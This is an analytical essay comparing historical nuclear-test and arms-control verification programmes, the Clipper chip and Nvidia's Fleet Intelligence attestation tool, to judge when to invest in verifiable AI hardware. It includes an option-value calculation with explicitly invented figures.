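The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. *Vela Uniform, the Nation’s Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, written more than two years into the talks, explains that the United States would sign only if an effective control system policed the ban. Scientists from East and West had outlined such a system in the summer of 1958, with about 170 monitoring posts on land. But American underground explosions that autumn produced weaker seismic waves than the scientists had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes would have been hard to distinguish from nuclear explosions.

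In 1959 the purpose of a nuclear test ban was clear, but nobody knew exactly which tests it would cover or how many inspections it would allow. On 2 September that year the Defense Department began a research programme in response to an expert panel's report, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran the programme as Project Vela. Spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to an annual rate of about $66 million in the second, or roughly $700 million in today's money. By comparison, FlexHEG projects have been granted about $4 million.

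The Vela satellites were soon needed to verify a treaty. In August 1963 the three governments signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first pair of satellites went into orbit that October, days after the treaty took effect and four years after the research began. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about whether it was one.

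The seismic half of the programme, Vela Uniform, had a much longer wait. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American negotiators wanted seven a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, and Moscow offered no more than three. Better seismology would have narrowed the gap by letting scientists identify more earthquakes from abroad, leaving fewer tremors to inspect. Four years of well-funded research had not been enough, though Soviet fears that inspectors would spy might have blocked a deal anyway.

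Between 1963 and 1971 Vela Uniform set off seven underground nuclear explosions to study their signals. In one of them, in 1966, engineers tested a way to cheat by exploding a small bomb in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity muffled the seismic signal about 70-fold. The programme had found a real weakness in its own method, which later negotiators had to take into account. Seismologists also learned that an explosion makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose deeper waves are equally strong, which gave them a practical way to tell the two apart.

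ARPA also paid for a worldwide network of about 120 identical seismographs. Earthquake scientists used its records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics, a large benefit that no one could have cited in a budget request in 1959. The agency, now called DARPA, says it also funded research and workshops in other countries.

Some of the money bought equipment with a short life. In 1965 ARPA completed an array of 525 seismometers spread over about 200 km of Montana, then closed it in 1978. A sister array in Norway, which opened in the early 1970s, is still running and is now part of the test-ban network. The original plan for 170 posts was never carried out in that form, so anyone who had manufactured its equipment in 1958 would have built the wrong system.

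### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could pool seismic data to monitor a complete test ban. The conference was not negotiating such a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened separate talks on one in 1977, but those talks stopped in 1980. The experts kept meeting, and ran three trials:

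- In 1984 about 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged summary figures, such as the time when a wave arrived and how strong it was.
- In 1991 about 60 stations in 34 countries exchanged full recordings as well. Analysts had to do a great deal of work by hand, and the group redesigned the system afterwards.
- In January 1995 the group began a trial of the new design, with a prototype data centre near Washington. This became the basis of the treaty's own network.

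Countries mostly contributed stations that they already operated, so the early trials cost little relative to what the group learned from them. Most of the waste came from two designs that the group tried and then replaced.

Formal negotiations to ban all nuclear tests began in January 1994, when the Group of Scientific Experts had been working for nearly 18 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The group's early work probably helped negotiators finish in under three years, because they could argue about a network that people had already operated. But it did not bring about the negotiations, which began after the Cold War had ended and both Moscow and Washington had stopped testing.

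The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted eight that had not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, bringing the total to nine. The signatories nevertheless set up an organisation to build the monitoring network in advance. The network now has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. On-site inspections, which could settle an ambiguous signal, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

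The time from start to use therefore depends heavily on what counts as use. Vela Uniform began in 1959 and produced intelligence about Soviet tests within a few years. The complete test ban it was meant to support opened for signature 37 years after the research began, and 30 years later the ban is still not binding.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

A smaller effort helped bring an older agreement into force. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. The dispute arose partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

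In May 1988 the two governments agreed that each would measure one of the other's explosions. The first took place in Nevada in August and the second in Kazakhstan in September. At each site the visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the visitors could calculate the explosion's energy from how fast the cable shortened. Comparing that figure with the seismic readings helped them correct for the local rock.

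Negotiators finished new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment had taken less than four months from the agreement to hold it to the last explosion, but the measuring equipment already existed. It addressed a technical dispute more than a decade old. Relations between the two countries were also improving rapidly, so the experiment alone can't explain the outcome.

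The on-site equipment had very little time to be useful. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty took effect, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under it. The equipment matched the treaty's rules, but the tests it was meant to measure had stopped. The AI equivalent would be a device that measured large training runs perfectly but became available after developers had found another way to improve their models.

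### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had more plutonium and enriched uranium than they needed after the Cold War, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that material removed from their weapons programmes would never return to them. Some of it was still in the shape of weapon parts, so inspectors could not look at it or take ordinary measurements without learning secrets about bomb design. Both governments had announced the aim, but neither had made a binding commitment to submit any material.

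Engineers answered the secrecy problem with an information barrier. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a shielded cabinet analysed the reading. The inspector saw only a green or red light for each agreed question:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade, with less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239?
3. Does its mass exceed an agreed minimum?

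A trusted execution environment in a chip works on the same idea and has the same weakness. The owner of the plutonium worried that the cabinet might leak secrets, and the inspector worried that the owner might have rigged the light. One remedy was to build several identical cabinets and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart. That works for a few large boxes with simple electronics, but it would be much harder with AI chips because scanning a finished chip is still an unsolved problem.

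In August 2000 American engineers demonstrated a verification system at Los Alamos on a real plutonium weapon part while Russian visitors watched. The partners also drafted a model legal agreement and studied how inspections might work at a large storage site in each country. In September 2002 they declared the technical task finished. By then both countries had new presidents who were less interested in the project. Neither country signed an agreement based on the draft, and inspectors never used the information barriers for their intended purpose.

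Other projects continued parts of the work. Russian and American laboratories kept developing one of the measuring systems and demonstrated it in Sarov, Russia, in 2009. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway built their own information barrier for a joint exercise in verifying warhead dismantlement. Researchers at Princeton later built one around a 1970s processor, because such an old, simple circuit has few places to hide a back door. The main things that survived were the concept, the list of questions and the people who understood them. The physical equipment had little value elsewhere.

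The Trilateral Initiative counts against the claim that working verification makes agreements more likely. Two rival countries and an international agency spent six years removing the main technical obstacle and still did not reach an agreement. One case can't refute the claim, since the equipment might have succeeded under different presidents. But the engineers had done about as much as anyone could to match the equipment to its future users' needs, and those users had helped choose what to measure. The project failed because they no longer wanted the measurement.

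### The Clipper chip, 1993

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, which scrambled telephone calls but let officials with legal authority unscramble them. The US National Security Agency had begun developing the chip's secret cipher in the 1980s. By the time of the announcement, the hardware was essentially finished, and AT&T planned to sell it in a device that attached to a telephone.

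The government adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994. The rule matched the hardware because the same government had produced both. Officials estimated that the system for storing the keys would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Each chip contained its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a block of data containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Officials who obtained both halves of the chip's key could recover the call's key and listen. The chip at the other end would not work unless the block passed a built-in check, so users could not leave the block out.

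Buyers had little reason to want the Clipper chip. They would pay for a function that served the police, and they could already get strong encryption software that gave the police no access. Foreign customers had even less reason to accept it, because the US government held the keys. The cipher was secret, so customers could not examine it themselves. The government let five outside experts review it in 1993, and they found no weakness, but their report persuaded few critics. Nearly all of the roughly 300 public comments on the proposed standard opposed it. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

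The built-in check was also weak. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that it was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try random blocks until one worked, usually in less than an hour. The call would then be encrypted as normal, but officials who intercepted it would find no usable key. Blaze published the flaw only months after the government adopted the standard. Earlier public testing might have found it while the designers could still fix it.

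The government became the main customer and ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices. By 1996 the Clipper programme had effectively ended. The US military still used the NSA's cipher in security cards for its messages, and the NSA published the cipher in 1998. As in the Trilateral Initiative, a component was put to another use but the complete system was not.

Unlike most proposals for verifiable AI hardware, Clipper gave officials access to the content of private calls. A well-designed verification device would release only an agreed fact, but a customer can't see that difference from outside the chip. The case is therefore good evidence for open designs and for having outsiders attack them early. It is weaker evidence of how customers would react to a device they could inspect, because Clipper's designers never gave them one.

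### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia, by contrast, first sold the necessary security features for another purpose. In March 2022 it announced the H100 with support for confidential computing, which lets customers process data on a cloud company's machine without the company being able to read it. Customers can check the machine by remote attestation before sending any data. Banks, hospitals and AI developers had reasons to want this whether or not any government wanted to know the chip's location.

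No American rule required location checks in 2022, and in March 2024 officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, still had no immediate plans for one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said that somebody would have to show that the technology was "workable" before BIS would try to require it, which is direct evidence for building prototypes early.

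Nvidia was wary of the idea. In August 2025, during the backdoor dispute, it insisted that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). By December it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install. The software could read information about a GPU but not change its settings or switch it off. Nvidia presented it as a way to find overheating or faulty chips, and it also showed customers where their machines were. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to stop smugglers while it remained voluntary, because an operator could decline to use it.

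The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available free of charge in May 2026. In its statement of 30 November, Nvidia describes it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The overseas providers that will have to use it are neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

About four and a half years passed between Nvidia's first confidential-computing GPU and the new requirement. The software went from a product in development to a condition of doing business in under a year because the hardware it needed was already in customers' data centres. Little of the original investment was wasted, since customers had bought the chips for other reasons. Nvidia announced the requirement before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act, acting on the prospect of a law.

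The timing of the announcement suggests that political pressure mattered more than engineering in the final stage. The announcement came three days before the Senate hearing where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The company had opposed mandatory tracking for more than a year while developing a tool that could support it.

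### What Fleet Intelligence cannot prove

The strongest evidence that Fleet Intelligence gathers concerns a chip's identity and firmware. Nvidia's technical description sets out four steps:

1. A program on the customer's server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device, which a verifier can trace back to Nvidia.
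3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

These checks run daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU produced the measurements and that its firmware is as expected. None of the four steps measures where the GPU is. The dashboard groups machines by the site the customer entered when enrolling them, and genuine chips would still pass if that site were wrong.

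Nvidia may have some other way to check the location during an audit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the tool can find a chip's approximate location, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how. If the tool relies on an internet address, an operator might be able to disguise the chip's location by routing traffic through another country. A timed challenge like the one from the Singapore server would give much better evidence.

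Attestation also leaves out many of the chips. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a setup guide, says that it works only on the Blackwell generation and newer. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can run Fleet Intelligence only without attestation, even though Hopper introduced confidential computing to Nvidia's GPUs. The guide also limits attestation in Fleet Intelligence to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, so a cloud company that uses the mode to protect its customers' data can't get this check at the same time.

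Chips that nobody enrols are a larger problem. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs, enrols 9,000 and secretly sells the rest. Its dashboard would show 9,000 genuine, healthy chips. An auditor would notice the missing 1,000 only by comparing the dashboard with complete sales records, which may be hard to assemble. Huang told the senators that chips had ended up in China through "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia stopped selling to one company, Megaspeed, after some attempts to inspect its shipments failed, but says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

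Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs measures how widely customers have installed the tool, not how many diverted chips it would catch. Even that coverage is small, since Nvidia sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year. Customers who installed the tool while it was optional were also unlikely to be the ones diverting chips.

Like any location tool, Fleet Intelligence can't show who is using a chip. Nvidia is addressing that by applying the Commerce Department's separate rules on remote access. The tool records how busy each GPU is, but it does so through a program on a server that the customer controls, so without further protection a dishonest operator might alter the record before sending it. The scheme also depends on trusting Nvidia, which makes the chips, issues the certificates and runs the service that evaluates the results. BIS may accept that arrangement, but the Chinese government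 would have no reason to accept it as proof that an American laboratory was complying with a treaty.

Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person, which is sensible given what the software can't establish. Until the company publishes the terms, Fleet Intelligence is evidence that a manufacturer can distribute a reporting tool quickly, but not that such a tool can stop smuggling.

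### Who paid while the rule was missing

The cases differ most usefully in whether anyone wanted the technology before a rule required it.

| Technology | From start of work to first use for verification | Demand in the meantime | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela satellites | 4 years | Military intelligence | None from the Soviet Union |
| International seismic network | About 20 years from the first expert meetings | Earthquake research and intelligence | Countries that hosted stations |
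| On-site measurement of nuclear tests | Under 4 months from agreement to trial, with existing equipment | Measuring each country's own tests | Both governments |
| Trilateral Initiative's information barriers | Never used as intended | Very little | Both governments and the IAEA |
| Clipper chip | Never widely used | Secure government telephones | Telephone buyers |
| Nvidia's attestation | About 4½ years | Confidential computing | Cloud companies |

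Seismographs and Nvidia's security features had other users, so the work stayed useful while governments decided what to do. The information barriers had almost no other users, so when the two governments lost interest there was nothing to keep the complete system going. Clipper shows that a second use isn't enough if it is small and most buyers dislike the first. A funder could therefore ask who would want each part of a verification device if no rule ever arrived. Key storage and attestation would still have users, but a counter that only a treaty inspector would read would not.

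Technology also arrived sooner when fewer parties had to agree to it. The United States could launch a satellite without asking Moscow, while an information barrier needed both governments to agree on what it measured, who built it and who checked it. Most of the delay in the seismic case was also political, so more engineers in 1976 would not have produced a treaty in 1980. The schedules in the earlier section include time for engineering and installation, but none for two rivals to accept the finished device.

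All the nuclear programmes discarded some equipment or designs, but developing them was often worth the money. The Group of Scientific Experts replaced its system after cheap trials with borrowed stations. Clipper's designers learned that their check was weak after the government had adopted a standard and ordered thousands of devices. Losses depended mainly on how much the sponsor had committed before letting outsiders test the design.

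### Where AI hardware differs

Countries can detect a nuclear explosion elsewhere from the waves it sends through the ground and air, without the testing country's cooperation, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Analysts can use satellites to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but not to identify the model being trained there. Most verifiable AI hardware has to sit inside the owner's building, so it is more like the information barriers than Vela's satellites. The quick success of 1963 is therefore a poor guide to how soon a treaty could rely on a secure processor.

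The test-ban network needs about 300 stations, while a scheme that put a device beside every AI chip might need millions. Chips are also harder to track than nuclear materials. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation. A chip in a warehouse gives off no comparable signal, and a smuggler can carry one in a suitcase.

Verification technology for nuclear tests stayed useful for decades because the physics did not change. A seismogram from 1965 is still good evidence about an explosion that year, and a seismic array from the early 1970s can still detect a test today. AI chips change every year or two, and training methods may change faster. An AI verification programme that waited 20 years for its treaty, as the Group of Scientific Experts did, would have to replace most of its hardware several times.

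Chipmakers have one advantage that Clipper's sponsors lacked. A company that wanted a secure telephone in 1994 could choose one without Clipper. A neocloud that wants the best AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia, so it may accept monitoring that it would otherwise refuse. This advantage will shrink if rival chips improve, and it doesn't apply to a government that makes its own chips.

Baker is more optimistic about the comparison. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI hardware could be reduced to ones that states have managed in nuclear arms control, where they disclosed the locations of nuclear sites and allowed inspectors near secret equipment. His rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspection could be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. But he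 acknowledges that governments probably care less about AI risks than they did about nuclear war, so they may tolerate less expense and intrusion.

Baker's most useful finding is that every one of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections of its declared sites, which persuaded governments to give inspectors more authority. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. Fleet Intelligence might become such a system for export controls, but it is unlikely to become one for a treaty with China.

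### Why four cases give no success rate

The success rate of these four programmes is a poor estimate of the chance that early work on AI hardware will succeed, because it depends on how success is defined. If success means that somebody later used part of the technology, all four succeeded, including Clipper. If it means that the complete system served its intended rule within ten years, test monitoring partly succeeded, because of the satellites, and the other three failed. Nvidia's attestation, the clearest commercial success of the four, fails this second test only because it had no intended rule.

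Even with an agreed definition, four cases are too few. Suppose two of them count as successes, and treat them as a random sample of independent programmes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of at least two successes in four is

1 − (1 − *p*)^4 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)^3

At *p* = 7%, the chance of two or more is a little under 3%, and at *p* = 93%, the chance of two or fewer is the same. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 93%, which rules out almost nothing a planner might have believed beforehand.

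The four cases were chosen because they are famous, left good records, and illustrate different outcomes, so they are not a random sample. Their success rate of one half comes from choosing two programmes that reached use and two that did not. Programmes that ended after a year of laboratory work are missing because few people wrote about them, and there may have been many.

Baker's evidence has a similar limitation. He finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for nuclear verification, but governments had already adopted those systems, so the finding can't show how often a proposed system is adopted. Such a review would leave out the Trilateral Initiative, for example, because it never produced a treaty. It would also miss any violation that went undetected.

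A better estimate would come from following every project on a complete list. The verification technology projects that the US Department of Energy funded in 1990 would be a good place to start, because they were chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. A researcher could record what each project was meant to check, whether any agreement used it within five, ten or twenty years, and how much of its equipment or knowledge was used for something else. Until somebody does that, a planner has to choose a probability of use by judgement and test whether a different probability would change the decision.

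## Calculating whether to start, stage the work or wait

The simplest way to check whether a different probability would change the decision is to multiply the chance of needing the hardware by the benefit of having it, then subtract the cost. This calculation assumes the planner must start now or never, but a planner who waits this year can still start next year, perhaps after reading a draft rule. The value of being able to choose later, with better information, is called option value.

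### What the later choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows how much the wild land will be worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Developing the land in the first period settles the second as well. An owner who leaves the land alone can decide again after learning more. If *D* and *W* are the second-period benefits of developed and wild land, and E means the average over possible outcomes, learning before choosing is worth

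E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*])

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice he would have made anyway. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, names three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

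Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to business investment. Fisher uses their example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the factory costs $100, a widget sells for $10 today, and the interest rate is 10%. From next year the price will be permanently either $15 or $5, with equal probability. An average income of $10 a year from next year is worth $100 today. Adding today's $10 sale brings the total to $110, an average profit of $10, so the factory is worth building by this simple calculation.

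A firm that waits a year learns the new price before deciding. At $15, the factory is worth $165 and the firm builds it for a profit of $65. At $5, it is worth $55 and the firm doesn't build. The average profit is $32.50, which is worth $29.55 today, so waiting beats building now by $19.55. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that an irreversible investment uses up the option to wait, and that a firm should count the value of that option as part of the cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that when construction takes no time, it can be right to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

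Fisher concludes that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental version measures the value of learning if the owner waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from waiting. In the factory example, a firm that committed today to building next year, whatever the price, would expect to make $9.09 in today's money. Learning the price before deciding raises that to $29.55, so the information is worth $20.45 after rounding. But postponing the project costs 91 cents of profit, which leaves a net gain of $19.55. The firm should decide whether to wait based on the net gain. For verification hardware, the loss from postponing could be far larger than 91 cents.

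Fisher also makes clear that postponing has option value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting. A planner who expects to know no more about the rules in 2028 than today would gain only interest on the unspent money from a two-year delay.

### Why a long lead time can count either way

The widget factory starts producing as soon as the firm pays for it. Economists who added construction time to the calculation got results that seem to conflict.

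*Time to build, option value, and investment decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) models projects in which a firm spends money in sequence, cannot build faster than a certain rate, and earns nothing until the project is finished. The firm can change its spending as news arrives. In this model, construction time can strengthen the case for delay. The firm must spend money long before it earns any, and the finished project may lose much of its value in the meantime, so the firm should require better prospects before starting.

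Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found that a long lag can have the opposite effect. They modelled a firm like an electricity company, which has to meet demand that grows on average but fluctuates at random. The firm pays a penalty for each unit of demand it can't meet and another, which may differ in size, for each unit of idle capacity. When a new plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the firm invest later. When it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible figures more uncertainty made the firm invest slightly earlier, in a smaller plant. Bar-Ilan and colleagues report that *Investment Lags* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1996) reached a similar result on timing.

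New information is less useful to someone who can't act on it quickly. If new capacity takes eight years to build, an electricity company that waits for proof of a shortage will then have eight years of shortage while it builds. Waiting also doesn't remove the main uncertainty, because demand can still change during the eight years after the company places the order.

Later papers found limits to this reversal. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworked the 1996 model and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when lags are short. When the lag is long enough, rising uncertainty first encourages investment and then discourages it. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that a firm facing a longer lag normally requires a better prospect before investing, unless it can recover enough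 of its money or the project's value grows fast enough.

These papers all analyze how uncertainty or delay changes the point at which a firm should commit. None shows that taking a long time makes a project worth doing.

### Which assumptions fit verifiable hardware

The electricity model fits this decision best in its penalty for shortage. A government that has signed an agreement and can't verify it is less secure or has to buy expensive substitutes for every year it waits, whereas a late project in Majd and Pindyck's model only earns its income later.

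The model's assumption about demand fits verification hardware badly. An electricity company expects demand to keep growing, so a plant that opens too early will eventually be needed, and it can supply any customer. Verification hardware may never be used, may go out of date in storage, or may measure something the rule doesn't cover. Bar-Ilan and colleagues prove that if the lag is long enough and the company doesn't discount future costs, its best plan is the same as if demand were certain to follow its average path. Planning for the average makes no sense for a treaty with a 40% chance of happening, because the average would be four-tenths of a treaty, which can't happen.

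Majd and Pindyck's model of flexible spending fits better, because a hardware programme can stop after the prototype and continue later. In practice, though, engineers leave for other jobs during a pause.

Neither model distinguishes between information that arrives on its own and information that comes only from spending money on the project. Pindyck made that distinction in later work on projects of uncertain cost, using the nuclear power plants of the 1980s as an example. A builder could learn how hard a plant was to complete only by building it, while the price of materials changed whether he built or not. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary draft by Crouzet and Eberly, uses Pindyck's model to explain why American companies cut research spending less than equipment spending in recessions. A drug company can learn whether a drug works only by running trials, so uncertainty gives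 it a reason to start them.

Suppose building is the only way to learn what a project costs, and ignore interest. If *V* is the payoff and *σ* measures how uncertain the cost is, the firm should start whenever the expected cost is below

*C*\* = (1 + *σ*²/2) × *V*

At *σ* = 0.4, the middle of the range that Crouzet and Eberly examine, *C*\* is 1.08*V*. The firm should begin even if it expects the whole project to cost up to 8% more than it is worth, because it can quit if the early work goes badly. But when the uncertainty comes entirely from outside, more uncertainty makes the firm hold off in Crouzet and Eberly's calculations.

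Verification hardware has both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can learn whether an enclosure resists attack only by building one and attacking it. But they will find out whether Washington and Beijing agree to limit training even if no one builds any hardware. The research therefore supports starting prototypes and attack tests early, and waiting longer before mass production.

The case for waiting is also weaker when the rules may be far off. *Wait and See* (Stokey 2016) models firms that expect a change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. If they know when the decision will come, they hold back investment until then. If the date is random, they wait only if the decision is likely enough to come soon. A rule with a 10% chance of arriving each year takes ten years on average, which is a long time to delay a prototype.

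### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A programme has two stages. Stage 1, design and a tested prototype, costs $20 million and takes two years. Stage 2, production and installation, costs $180 million and takes three years. The need for the hardware arises in year 3 (a 10% chance), in year 6 (30%) or never (60%). Once the need arises, each year without working hardware costs *d* million dollars.

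The planner can build everything now, do stage 1 now and leave stage 2 until the need arises, or do nothing until then. Building everything now finishes in year 5, which is two years late if the need arises in year 3 and in time if it arises in year 6. Pausing after stage 1 makes the hardware three years late whenever the need arises, and doing nothing until then makes it five years late.

| Plan | Expected spending ($m) | Expected years late | Expected total cost ($m) |
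|---|---|---|---|
| Full start now | 200 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 200 + 0.2*d* |
| Stage 1 now, stage 2 on need | 20 + 0.4 × 180 = 92 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 92 + 1.2*d* |
| Wait | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 80 + 2*d* |

Waiting and staging cost the same when 80 + 2*d* = 92 + 1.2*d*, which gives *d* = 15. Staging and a full start cost the same when 92 + 1.2*d* = 200 + 0.2*d*, which gives *d* = 108. The planner should wait if a year's delay costs less than $15 million, do stage 1 and pause if it costs between $15 million and $108 million, and make a full start if it costs more.

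Comparing only a full start with waiting, and leaving out the staged plan, can be an expensive mistake. The first two options break even at about $67 million a year, so at *d* = 80 a planner comparing only those two would choose the full start, with an expected cost of $216 million instead of $240 million for waiting. The staged plan has an expected cost of $188 million.

Staging does well here because stage 1 costs a tenth of the total but removes two of the five years. If the prototype cost as much as production, staging would be much less attractive.

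### How the thresholds move

Each row of the next table changes only one assumption. In the rows that change the chance of need, a need in year 6 remains three times as likely as one in year 3.

| Change | Wait if *d* is below | Start fully if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 108 |
| Need is 20% likely instead of 40% | 40 | 288 |
| Need is 80% likely | 2.5 | 18 |
| Any need arises in year 3 | 15 | 270 |
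| Any need arises in year 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Misfit is 50% likely | 15 | 288 |
| Misfit is 80% likely | 15 | 828 |
| A later stage 2 takes half as long | 15 | 270 |
| Holding the team together in a pause costs $3m a year | 29 | 97 |

The chance that the hardware will be needed strongly affects both thresholds. A planner who thinks a year's delay would cost $50 million should start the full project if the need is 80% likely, but build only the prototype if it is 20% likely.

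An earlier need makes a full start less attractive. If the need can come only in year 3, even an immediate full start is two years late and saves only one year compared with pausing. If it can come only in year 6, a full start saves three years. Someone who expects the need very soon should be less willing to pay for the whole programme at once and should look for something quicker.

Let *m* be the chance of misfit, in which the finished hardware can't check the rule that governments adopt, and suppose the team then has to do stage 2 again once the need has arisen. A team that paused would already know the rule before it began stage 2. For the full start, the repeat adds 0.4 × 180*m* = 72*m* to the expected spending. It also makes the hardware three years late whenever there is a misfit, so the expected years late become

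0.2(1 − *m*) + 1.2*m* = 0.2 + *m*

Setting the new total equal to the cost of staging gives

200 + 72*m* + (0.2 + *m*)*d* = 92 + 1.2*d*, and so *d* = (108 + 72*m*) / (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.5 the threshold is $288 million a year, and at *m* = 0.8 it is $828 million. It rises at an increasing rate because misfit wastes the money spent and also cancels the time saved. If misfit were certain, a full start would never be worthwhile, however costly the delay.

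The formula slightly overstates the expected cost of a full start. If the need arises in year 3, stage 2 has been under way for only one year, and a team that sees the mismatch can stop and save perhaps $120 million. Including that saving lowers the threshold at *m* = 0.5 from $288 million to $276 million, so the conclusion hardly changes.

A prototype can also turn out to be wrong for the eventual rule. If there were a 50% chance that the team had to repeat stage 1 as well once it knew the rule, the threshold between waiting and staging would rise from $15 million to $40 million, and waiting would make sense for many more planners.

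If better design tools cut a later stage 2 to 18 months, an optimistic figure for production and installation, the staged plan would cost 92 + 0.6*d*, and a full start would be worthwhile only if *d* exceeded $270 million a year. If the tools also halved the length of a later stage 1, the lower threshold would rise to $30 million, because a planner who waited would lose less time.

The last row of the table includes the cost of a pause. The staged plan pays the team to stand by for one year if the need arises in year 3, and otherwise for four years, until it becomes clear in year 6 whether the need will arise at all. The average is 3.7 years, or $11.1 million. With this cost included, a planner who thinks delay would cost $20 million a year should wait rather than build a prototype and keep the team on standby.

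The chance that the prototype will fail doesn't affect the upper threshold. A full start also includes stage 1, so under either programme the failure would appear in year 2, after the same $20 million had been spent. The risk of failure is a reason to do stage 1 early, so that there is time to try something else.

### What an early signal would be worth

Suppose the planner could learn at the end of year 2, with complete reliability, whether the need would ever arise. The team would do stage 1 at once, then go straight on to stage 2 if the answer was yes and close the programme if it was no. The expected cost would be

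20 + 0.4 × 180 + 0.2*d* = 92 + 0.2*d*

That is $108 million less than a full start, whatever *d* is, because there is a 60% chance of not having to spend $180 million. When such a signal is available, committing fully on the first day is never the best plan.

The information itself may be worth less than $108 million. At *d* = 50, a planner without the signal would already choose to stage the work, at an expected cost of $152 million. The signal reduces that to $102 million, so the planner should pay at most $50 million for it. Traeger points out this difference between what a planner gains by not committing and what the information is worth to someone who has already decided not to commit.

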